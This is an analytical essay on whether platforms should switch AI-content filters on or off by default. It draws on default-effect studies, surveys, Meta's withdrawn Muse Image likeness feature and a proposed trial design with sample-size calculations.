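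Another of their experiments supports the second view. They told 681 people about the default for a set of fittings, and asked some of them to note briefly why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each. The gap between the two defaults was 4.4 fittings among people who only read about the default and 2.4 among those who also wrote notes. If people in the first group had kept the default because they agreed with it, thinking about reasons should not have changed so many people's choices. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no such effect, but those who didn't have to wait were already taking more than three minutes, so this doesn't contradict White and colleagues' finding that defaults weaken when people have time to think.

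A platform should announce its default, because this is honest and probably won't weaken the default's effect. But it can't treat users who keep the default as having agreed to it. Describing what each option would remove and keep might prompt users to weigh both, though a description they skim is unlikely to work as well as notes they write themselves.

These findings also come from choices people could see. Announcing a filter that sits in a menu would work more like Ofcom's pop-ups. It would tell most users for the first time that the setting exists, which could matter much more than explaining its purpose.

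### When the platform profits from the default

A platform may have a financial interest in the default it sets. Several of the largest platforms now make AI generators and also host what people create with them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company offers its image generator, Muse Image, free for everyday use, sells heavier use by subscription and plans to offer the tool to advertisers. It would be awkward to sell these images to advertisers while hiding them from users by default.

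People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, a briefing from a network of campaign groups, argues that platforms design recommendations to keep people scrolling because this earns them more from advertising. If AI videos hold attention at little expense, a filter could cost the platform money. Platforms can also have a financial reason to filter, because a feed full of slop may drive people to a rival. Deezer pays royalties according to streams, so it has a financial reason to keep out tracks that fraudsters upload for bots to play.

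A platform's conflict of interest means that outsiders shouldn't rely on its word about a default, though it doesn't prove that the default is wrong. The landlord experiment suggests that users won't correct a self-interested default by opting out.

Thaler and Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that nobody should adopt a policy they would be unwilling to defend in public. A platform's public defence of its default for an AI filter should include how many people chose the filter when asked with no option pre-selected, and how each default affected viewing time and revenue. Saying that the default gives people the best experience is not enough, because a platform could say that about any default.

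**Easy exit.** Lemken describes a laboratory experiment in which the default was to donate the maximum. When people had to solve small puzzles to opt out, 59% kept the default, compared with 34% when they didn't. Lemken counts an opt-out as costly if it takes more than a minute or costs more than a euro. TikTok's slider would fall within those limits for users who know where it is, because moving it takes seconds. A fairer test would time how long ordinary users take to find it from the feed. The control also has to work as described. People vs Big Tech objects to buttons such as "do not show content like this" that let similar posts through, and a "hide AI" option would have the same fault on a platform that has labeled only a third of its AI posts.

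An outside auditor could check whether a platform's published reasons for its default are true. This requires data only the platform has, including how many people changed the setting and what the filter removed from people's feeds. Without that data, researchers have so far had to upload test files or count posts by hand. An audit can show that a platform misreported the effects of its default, but people could still disagree about whether the goal was good.

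**Third-party filters.** People vs Big Tech wants the EU to consider requiring the largest platforms to open their systems to independent services that would select or moderate content for users. A user could pick an AI filter from a newspaper, a charity or an artists' association, much as Bluesky's users already subscribe to outside labelling services. An organisation that earns nothing from AI videos would decide what counts as AI and how strictly to filter it. Auditors could also compare its results with those of the platform's own filter.

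Even with outside filters available, the platform still chooses the default for anyone who never picks one, which is likely to be most users. An outside service may also have less information about each post if the platform has stripped the provenance signals or won't share its detection results. The service can have its own interests too, so an artists' association might filter more harshly than most viewers want. Someone would still have to handle appeals from creators whose work the service marked by mistake. Outside filters would mainly help people with strong views, for whom one platform-wide filter is least likely to be right.

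### Costs to people who didn't choose

A default could suit every viewer and still be unfair to creators whose work the platform mistakenly labels as AI. They lose far more views if an AI filter is on by default than if users have to turn it on.

Nobody has a right to an audience, and platforms don't recommend most posts. But an illustrator whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-made has a more specific complaint than low reach, because the platform has made a false statement about the work and then limited its audience on that basis. At a minimum, the platform owes the illustrator a quick correction, and it owes more care over accuracy when a label has bigger consequences.

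People who use AI openly have a different complaint, because the label on their work is correct. They can't reasonably object when a viewer chooses to avoid AI work for any reason, including a belief that image generators exploit artists. But when the filter is on by default, most of the views they lose would have come from people who never expressed that preference. Creators who hide their use of AI keep those views if the platform doesn't catch them, so the default puts honest creators at a disadvantage.

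Human artists, however, have a legitimate interest in the filter being on by default. When the filter is off, their drawings compete for space with images that anyone can produce by the thousand, and viewers who would have preferred the drawings may never see them.

Viewers can also lose out if they trust a filter that misses many fakes. A platform that advertises a filter encourages that trust, so it should tell people roughly how many fakes get through. It may be reluctant to do this because, in the trial with children, a similar message seemed to put some of them off the protective default.

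### Should the filter be on for adults?

There is a serious case for filtering out AI content by default. Many people dislike AI content and will never find the filter themselves. Some labeled posts are realistic fakes, and a label doesn't fully undo their influence. The platform already selects everything in a recommended feed, so a filter doesn't interfere with a natural order of posts. People who want AI content can still turn the filter off.

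But the reasons to leave AI content unfiltered for adults are stronger. Users learn from a "Made with AI" label how someone made a post, but little about whether it is true, harmful or good. The category includes faked war footage, but also a clear animation of how a heart valve works and a short film by someone who couldn't afford actors. A platform that hides the whole category decides for adults that they shouldn't see a post because of the lawful method used to make it. People who dislike an AI post can scroll past it, as they do with any other post.

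Mistakes under a filter-on default are also harder to notice. People who see too many AI videos notice, complain and have a reason to look for the setting, but people who would have enjoyed the filtered videos don't know they are missing anything. Mistakes under a filter-on default can therefore last for years, while those under a filter-off default have some chance of being corrected. Tastes also change with exposure, and a filter would prevent many people from finding out whether they like a new medium.

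A general filter also does not reliably protect people from deception. It catches creators who are open about using AI more easily than people who set out to deceive, so it would remove much harmless material and let some of the most dangerous material through to viewers who believe they are protected. It would also give creators a reason to stop disclosing their use of AI.

There is no good evidence that most people want platforms to filter out AI content for them. In Deezer's survey, only a minority of music streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs, although such songs are a known source of streaming fraud.

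Supporters of a filter can answer some of these objections. Mistakes under a filter-off default correct themselves only if annoyed users can find the setting, and in practice few do. People also can't scroll past a convincing fake if they don't know it is one. New evidence could also shift the argument from preference in the filter's favour, for example if most new users on a video platform chose to reduce AI content with nothing pre-selected.

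On current evidence, a platform isn't justified in silently hiding or reducing all marked AI content for adults. Its marks are too incomplete, it knows too little about what people want, and honest creators would lose a lot. A filter that hides only marked fakes of real events is easier to defend, because it rests on the harm to people who would believe the fakes rather than on a guess about what viewers like. Even then, the platform should let creators appeal, since satire and news reports about a fake may contain the same footage.

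Leaving the filter off by default doesn't respect users' choices if the control is in a menu that few people open. A platform that says adults should decide for themselves has to make sure they can learn that the control exists and find it easily.

### Meta's Instagram image feature

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image with a feature that let people mention a public Instagram account in a prompt and use its photos to make new pictures. Marketing Edge reprinted the original announcement, in which Meta suggested uses such as event invitations and promised "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time". Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) that the feature covered every adult with a public account unless they opted out, and that Meta did not notify people when someone made an image with their likeness.

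The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a CNET reporter who took less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate. The colleague didn't know about it until someone told her.

Users began posting instructions for opting out. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings, and the talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness. On 10 July Meta removed the feature, saying it had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". Meta's statement didn't mention bringing it back, though some coverage, including Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026), called it "paused".

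In Meta's defence, the photos were already public, and anyone could have saved one and uploaded it to another image generator. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, agrees that the technology wasn't particularly new. Meta also said it had built in protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. If the feature had been off by default, few people would have turned it on, so users would have had hardly any accounts to mention.

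The last point counts against Meta, because silence can't justify including people in a feature that works only because they don't know they are part of it. Meta published no evidence that most account holders would have agreed. Defaults are usually defended on the grounds that people were told and can opt out, but neither defense holds here. Meta announced the feature in a press release, which is a poor way to reach hundreds of millions of account holders. Opting out would stop new pictures but wouldn't recall those that people had already downloaded and shared.

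Even the opt-out may not have worked properly. *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users said the setting turned itself back on. Meta has not confirmed this, but if it happened, people who had deliberately opted out lost that choice without knowing.

The main difference from an AI filter is who bears the cost of a wrong default.

| | Filter-on default for adults | Meta's image feature |
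|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Viewers who want less AI content | People making pictures, and Meta |
| Who pays if the default is wrong | Viewers who miss posts, and creators | The person in the picture |
| Would they notice? | Creators might; viewers rarely | Only if someone told them |
| Does changing the setting undo it? | For future posts | For future pictures only |

A filter mostly affects what its user sees, so the platform can at least ask whether that user would have chosen it. Meta's feature used one person's face for another person's benefit, so it was acceptable only if the person in the picture agreed, whatever the people making pictures preferred.

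Meta could also have asked permission with little trouble, by sending a request the first time someone mentioned an account. Only people whose photos someone wanted to use would have received one. This would have greatly weakened SAG-AFTRA's complaint that the feature encouraged replicas people hadn't agreed to.

Meta reversed the default within three days, mainly because of public protest rather than because people could opt out in their settings. Veiga (2026), in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, attributes the reversal to criticism from users and Hollywood. Actors have a union and famous faces, and anyone can understand why they would object to a stranger making pictures of them. An illustrator whose drawings are wrongly hidden by a filter has neither advantage, and may notice only that fewer people are seeing the drawings.

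## Choosing a default and testing it

To choose a default for an AI filter, a platform needs to know how many of its users want less AI content and how much people lose when the setting is wrong for them. Surveys give a rough idea of how many want less, and a trial on new users can check both numbers.

### What surveys say about demand

Most people want platforms to label AI content. The Daily Tribune (2026) reports a survey by YouGov and the media-monitoring company Meltwater in which 86% of nearly 10,000 people in seven countries thought AI-generated content should be disclosed. In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, 71% of 1,509 American adults favoured compulsory labels in mid-2025, 6% opposed them, and 23% answered "neither" or "not sure".

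Reports on a survey can misstate what it asked. Pew, an American polling organisation, found that 76% of US adults thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made something. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reported this as 76% wanting AI content labelled.

Neither question is about filters, and someone may want a label on an AI video and still be happy to watch it. Support is much lower and more varied when the question is closer to filtering. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes*, a CNET survey of American social media users found 51% wanted better labelling, 21% wanted a total ban on AI content on social media and 11% found such content useful or entertaining.

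In Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026), 68% of 2,004 UK adults said the amount of AI content they encountered across the internet sometimes or often overwhelmed them. Tools for Humanity, which paid for the poll, builds technology for proving that a user is human, so it benefits if people worry about AI online.

People's reports of what they have done may be a better guide. Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026) asked 2,250 social media users in the US, the UK and Australia whether they had muted, unfollowed or blocked an account because its content felt like AI slop. Half of Gen Z had, compared with 29% of baby boomers, and the average across four generations was about 40%. But the question described slop as "low-effort or repetitive", which also fits plenty of human work.

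The share of users who want less AI content could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. Much depends on what people think "AI content" means. When YouGov asked 2,014 British adults in February 2026 about AI in journalism, 71% wanted disclosure if AI had summarised articles, 60% if it had suggested ideas for them and 49% if it had only proofread them. A platform's own survey should define AI content the way its filter does. LeeYouk similarly gave people separate definitions of fully and partially AI-generated content before asking which posts they had seen.

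Averages can also hide the preferences of heavy users, whom the default affects most. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. Opinions about AI content could split in the same way.

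Viewing data can't replace asking people what they want to see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults saw a mock feed of eight posts, then divided a fixed number of coins among types of post, giving more to those they wanted to see more often. The researchers looked for people who gave low-quality news at most one coin but had engaged with it anyway. A platform that relied on viewing time would assume these people like low-quality news. Dividing coins also lets people show how strongly they feel, which a yes/no question doesn't.

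A useful survey question would offer the same options as the real control, in random order, with "no preference" among them. It would also include a rough estimate of how much AI content the filter misses. Some people who want AI content gone may not care about a filter that removes less than half of it.

### Comparing the two defaults

Suppose the filter is in a settings menu that almost nobody opens. If it is off, the people who want less AI content lose out. If it is on, the others do. The filter-on default does less harm when:

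w × L1 > (1 − w) × L2

Here w is the share of users who want less AI content, L1 is what each of them loses without the filter, and L2 is what each of the others loses with it. If 60 of 100 users want less AI content and both losses are 1, the total loss is 60 with the filter off and 40 with it on. In the table, L1 stays at 1 and L2 varies.

| Loss to each person who doesn't want the filter (L2) | Harm with filter off | Harm with filter on | Less harmful default |
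|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | On |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | On |
| 1.5 | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | Off |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | Off |

The two defaults are equally harmful when L2 ÷ L1 equals w ÷ (1 − w), which is 1.5 here. If only 21% want less AI content, like the share who wanted a ban in the CNET survey, the filter should be on only if the others lose at most about a quarter as much. If 68% want less, it should be on unless the others lose more than twice as much. The default can therefore depend on which survey question is used to estimate w.

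Either loss could be larger. A viewer who dislikes AI videos may see dozens a day, and some could be fakes that mislead them. A fan of AI videos may lose favourites, but the feed replaces them with other posts, some of which the fan will enjoy just as much.

The rule as written counts everyone who doesn't ask for less AI content as losing from a filter, including people who don't care. There may be many such people, so counting them this way can badly distort the result. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reports that responses to all seven uses of AI that Pew asked about leaned negative, but many people had no opinion either way. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 49% of Americans viewed businesses' use of AI to create adverts negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally.

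If opinions about AI posts split like that and neutral people lost nothing either way, only the 19% would lose from a filter. Turning it on by default would then do less harm than leaving it off, unless each person in that group lost more than 2.6 times as much as each person who dislikes AI content would lose without the filter. If the neutral 32% also lost from the filter, that threshold would fall to just under 1.

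The rule also leaves out creators. If 60 in 100 viewers want less AI content and the wrong default harms each viewer equally, turning the filter on saves 20 units of harm for every 100 viewers. That saving shrinks when wrongly marked artists and people who disclosed their use of AI lose views, and grows when human artists gain them. It also shrinks when viewers wrongly believe that the filter catches everything.

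A weak filter makes both L1 and L2 smaller, because it neither helps nor annoys anyone much. It doesn't reduce the harm from false confidence, which probably grows as the filter misses more. A platform with poor coverage should therefore want a wide margin before it turns the filter on for everyone. So should a platform that takes seriously the objections to deciding for adults.

### When to ask instead

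If the rule gives different answers for plausible values of w and L2, the platform can ask each new user to choose. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American company that for a time required new staff to state whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. Early enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when staff had to sign up themselves. Their model suggests that requiring a choice works better than any default when people tend to put off changing a setting and want very different things, but that a default works better when people understand the subject poorly.

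An AI filter probably meets the first two conditions. The third depends on the question. As a rough calculation, suppose the wrong setting causes someone a minute of irritation a month, or 12 minutes a year. If 60 in 100 people want less AI content, the better default leaves 40 in 100 with the wrong setting, which averages 4.8 minutes per user a year. Asking a question that takes five seconds and that one in five people answer wrongly would average about 2.5 minutes, nearly all of it from the wrong answers. Asking is better than the default only if fewer than about 39% of people answer wrongly.

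Asking people which setting they want is harder to justify if nearly all of them want the same one. If 95 in 100 wanted less AI content, a filter-on default would take an average of 0.6 minutes of each person's time, and asking would do better only if fewer than about one person in 23 chose the wrong setting.

The platform should therefore focus on making the question clear rather than short. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested an interview in which a language model helped people describe the feed they wanted by suggesting refinements and raising difficult cases. Of the participants, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% did not. A stripped-down version did no better than the baseline. A sign-up screen has no room for an interview, but it could show a faked news clip and a retouched holiday photo and ask about each.

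For existing users, a platform can leave the filter as it is and show a prompt with the same question. That way, the filter doesn't change without their knowledge, and they don't have to find the setting themselves.

### One default or several

A platform could set different defaults for different ages or topics. This helps only if the groups fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If 70% of older users and 55% of younger ones want less AI content, and everyone loses equally from having the wrong default, filter-on is better for both groups, so separate defaults change nothing.

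Age is a poor basis for choosing a default for adults. In Sprout Social's survey, baby boomers had the strongest aversion to AI slop, with 56% very unlikely to interact with it. But they were the least likely to have muted an account over it, and 19% said they never saw any, possibly because they didn't recognise it. Gen Z was the most likely to mute such accounts but also more open to the content, with 34% at least somewhat likely to engage with it. Turning filters on by default would help older users most, because they dislike AI content and do the least about it, but many people in each generation would disagree with any setting chosen for their age.

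The choice of default is clearer for children, since half of those in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial chose the restricted option unprompted. But that option covered harmful content, so a platform would need to ask teenagers about AI content separately.

Topic is a better basis for separate defaults. Few people want to see a realistic fake of a flood or battle presented as real, so L2 is close to zero for such posts, even if it is high for AI animation. This supports the narrow filter from the previous section, which hides only marked fakes of real events, but the platform would need a classifier to tell these fakes from other AI posts.

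### Running the trial

The trial should randomly assign new users to at least five groups. Three groups see a question about the filter at sign-up, with "off" pre-selected, "on" pre-selected or neither pre-selected. The other two groups see no question and can find the filter in a menu, where it starts off for one group and on for the other. Ofcom's trials left out the group with no question and the filter on.

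The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference the platform wants to detect:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p1 and p2 are the two shares. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 24% to 29%, about the effect of listing examples in Ofcom's sign-up trial, takes about 1,220 people per group. Ofcom had about 700 per group, so its chance of detecting a rise that size was only slightly better than even. Testing whether better signposting raises use of a hard-to-find filter from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 people per group.

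The platform should record every change to the setting and count everyone it assigned to a group, including those who later leave. Otherwise, if a filter-on default drives away fans of AI videos, the people who remain will make the default look popular. A filter-off default could also drive people away. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *YouTube's AI slop surge risks brand safety and viewer trust*, 49% of US adults said they would use social platforms less, or stop, if AI content in their feeds grew. People often overstate such intentions, so the trial should measure time spent and accounts closed.

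To measure how much AI content people see, reviewers should check a random sample of the posts people were actually shown, without knowing which group each feed came from. Counting only the posts that the platform has marked as AI would make any filter look good. If a filter cuts the AI share from 20% to 12%, about 330 posts per group would be enough to detect the drop, but the sample should be larger because posts in one person's feed resemble each other.

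**Mistaken beliefs.** At the end, people in every group should judge a set of unlabelled posts and say how much AI content they think their feed contains. The set should mix genuine pictures and true claims with fakes, as in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The effects are small, so detecting a rise in trust in unlabelled images like the one Pawelczyk and colleagues found would take about 4,800 people per group if each judged one post. Having each person judge a dozen posts would reduce that number considerably.

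**Effects on creators.** A trial on a small share of viewers can't measure how creators would respond to a full launch. If a tenth of viewers get the filter on by default, a post labeled as AI-made loses about 8% of its potential views, compared with 78% after a full launch. Few creators would hide their use of AI to avoid an 8% loss. The platform could instead switch the default in one whole country and compare how often creators apply the label there and in similar countries. Creators with audiences abroad would still lose fewer views than in a full launch.

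The trial should last at least several months, since the gap between defaults can narrow with time. After two or three months, the platform should ask a random half of each group what setting they want, with nothing pre-selected. Asking everyone would distort the retention figures, because the question would prompt people to revisit the setting.

The answers can show whether the default fits. If about 60% of people want less AI content whichever default they had, the preference is probably real and the platform can follow it. If most people in each group want whatever they were given, the platform has learned little about what they would want without a default.

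### Signs that a default is failing

Some failures look like success in a platform's usual statistics.

| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| People keep a setting they don't want | Few opt out under either default, but many pick another option when asked |
| The setting resets | People are back on the default with no record of having changed it |
| The control is too deep | Few people open the menu, while many mute AI accounts or report AI posts |
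| The filter works on few posts | Reviewers find almost as many AI posts with the filter on as with it off |
| Creators stop disclosing | Creator-applied labels fall, but reviewers find as many AI posts as before |
| The platform marks human work | Creators win a growing number of appeals |

The third sign may already be visible. If roughly 40% of users have muted or unfollowed an account over what felt like slop, and only about 2% change a buried setting, many people who would use a filter are instead removing accounts from their feeds one at a time.

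LinkedIn made its "seems like AI slop" button easy to reach. More than a million people clicked it within weeks in the summer of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, which suggests strong demand for an easy control. The writer's own feed was still full of slop. That is only one feed, but the number of clicks doesn't measure the button's effect. LinkedIn could measure it by comparing how the share of AI posts in people's feeds changes after they click the button with the change for similar people who haven't clicked it.

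### What outsiders can check

Regulators, journalists and researchers can open a new test account to see which setting applies to someone who does nothing, and how many taps it takes to change it. Sitra (2024), a Finnish public innovation fund, ran these checks on eight platforms for feeds without personalised recommendations. On Facebook and Instagram, users needed two clicks to reach such a feed and could not keep it as their default. LinkedIn offered both a lasting choice and a temporary one, and got the top rating. The platforms have changed since, but the same checks would work for an AI filter. Testers should also reinstall the app, update it and log in on a second phone to see whether the chosen setting stays in place.

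To measure what a filter does, testers can run pairs of accounts that follow the same people and watch the same videos, turning the filter on for only one account in each pair. They then count the AI posts in each feed by hand. They need many pairs because two identical accounts can get quite different feeds by chance. Testers can also upload AI-made files and count how many the platform labels. They should check both the phone app and the website, since Rijsbosch and colleagues note that Instagram's labels were missing from its web version in the 2025 audit.

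Test accounts can't show how many real users change a setting or what they believe about their feeds. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that large platforms run experiments all the time but rarely disclose them, and work with outside academics only in a few selected cases. Researchers can build browser extensions that change what volunteers see, but these extensions don't work in phone apps.

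Bluesky is more open, because outsiders can build feeds and moderation services for its users. A research team could offer a feed with an AI filter, randomise whether the filter starts on or off, and measure how many people change the setting. This would be the first direct evidence from a live platform about an AI filter's default. The feed's users would have chosen both Bluesky and the feed, though, so they would probably care more about settings than a typical TikTok user.

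The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions and the reasons for them, but it is a poor source on labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Sekwenz, which found that most of the recorded measures against content tagged as "synthetic media" restricted its visibility rather than labelling it. The database also leaves out users' settings and how many people saw a post, so researchers can't use it to work out coverage, retention or exposure.

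It may be more useful for tracking how Meta enforces its December rule. When Meta stops recommending an undisclosed AI post in the EU, it is restricting the post's visibility for breaking its rules, and that should produce an entry. A rise in such entries would show that Meta was enforcing the rule, but not how many undisclosed posts it had missed.
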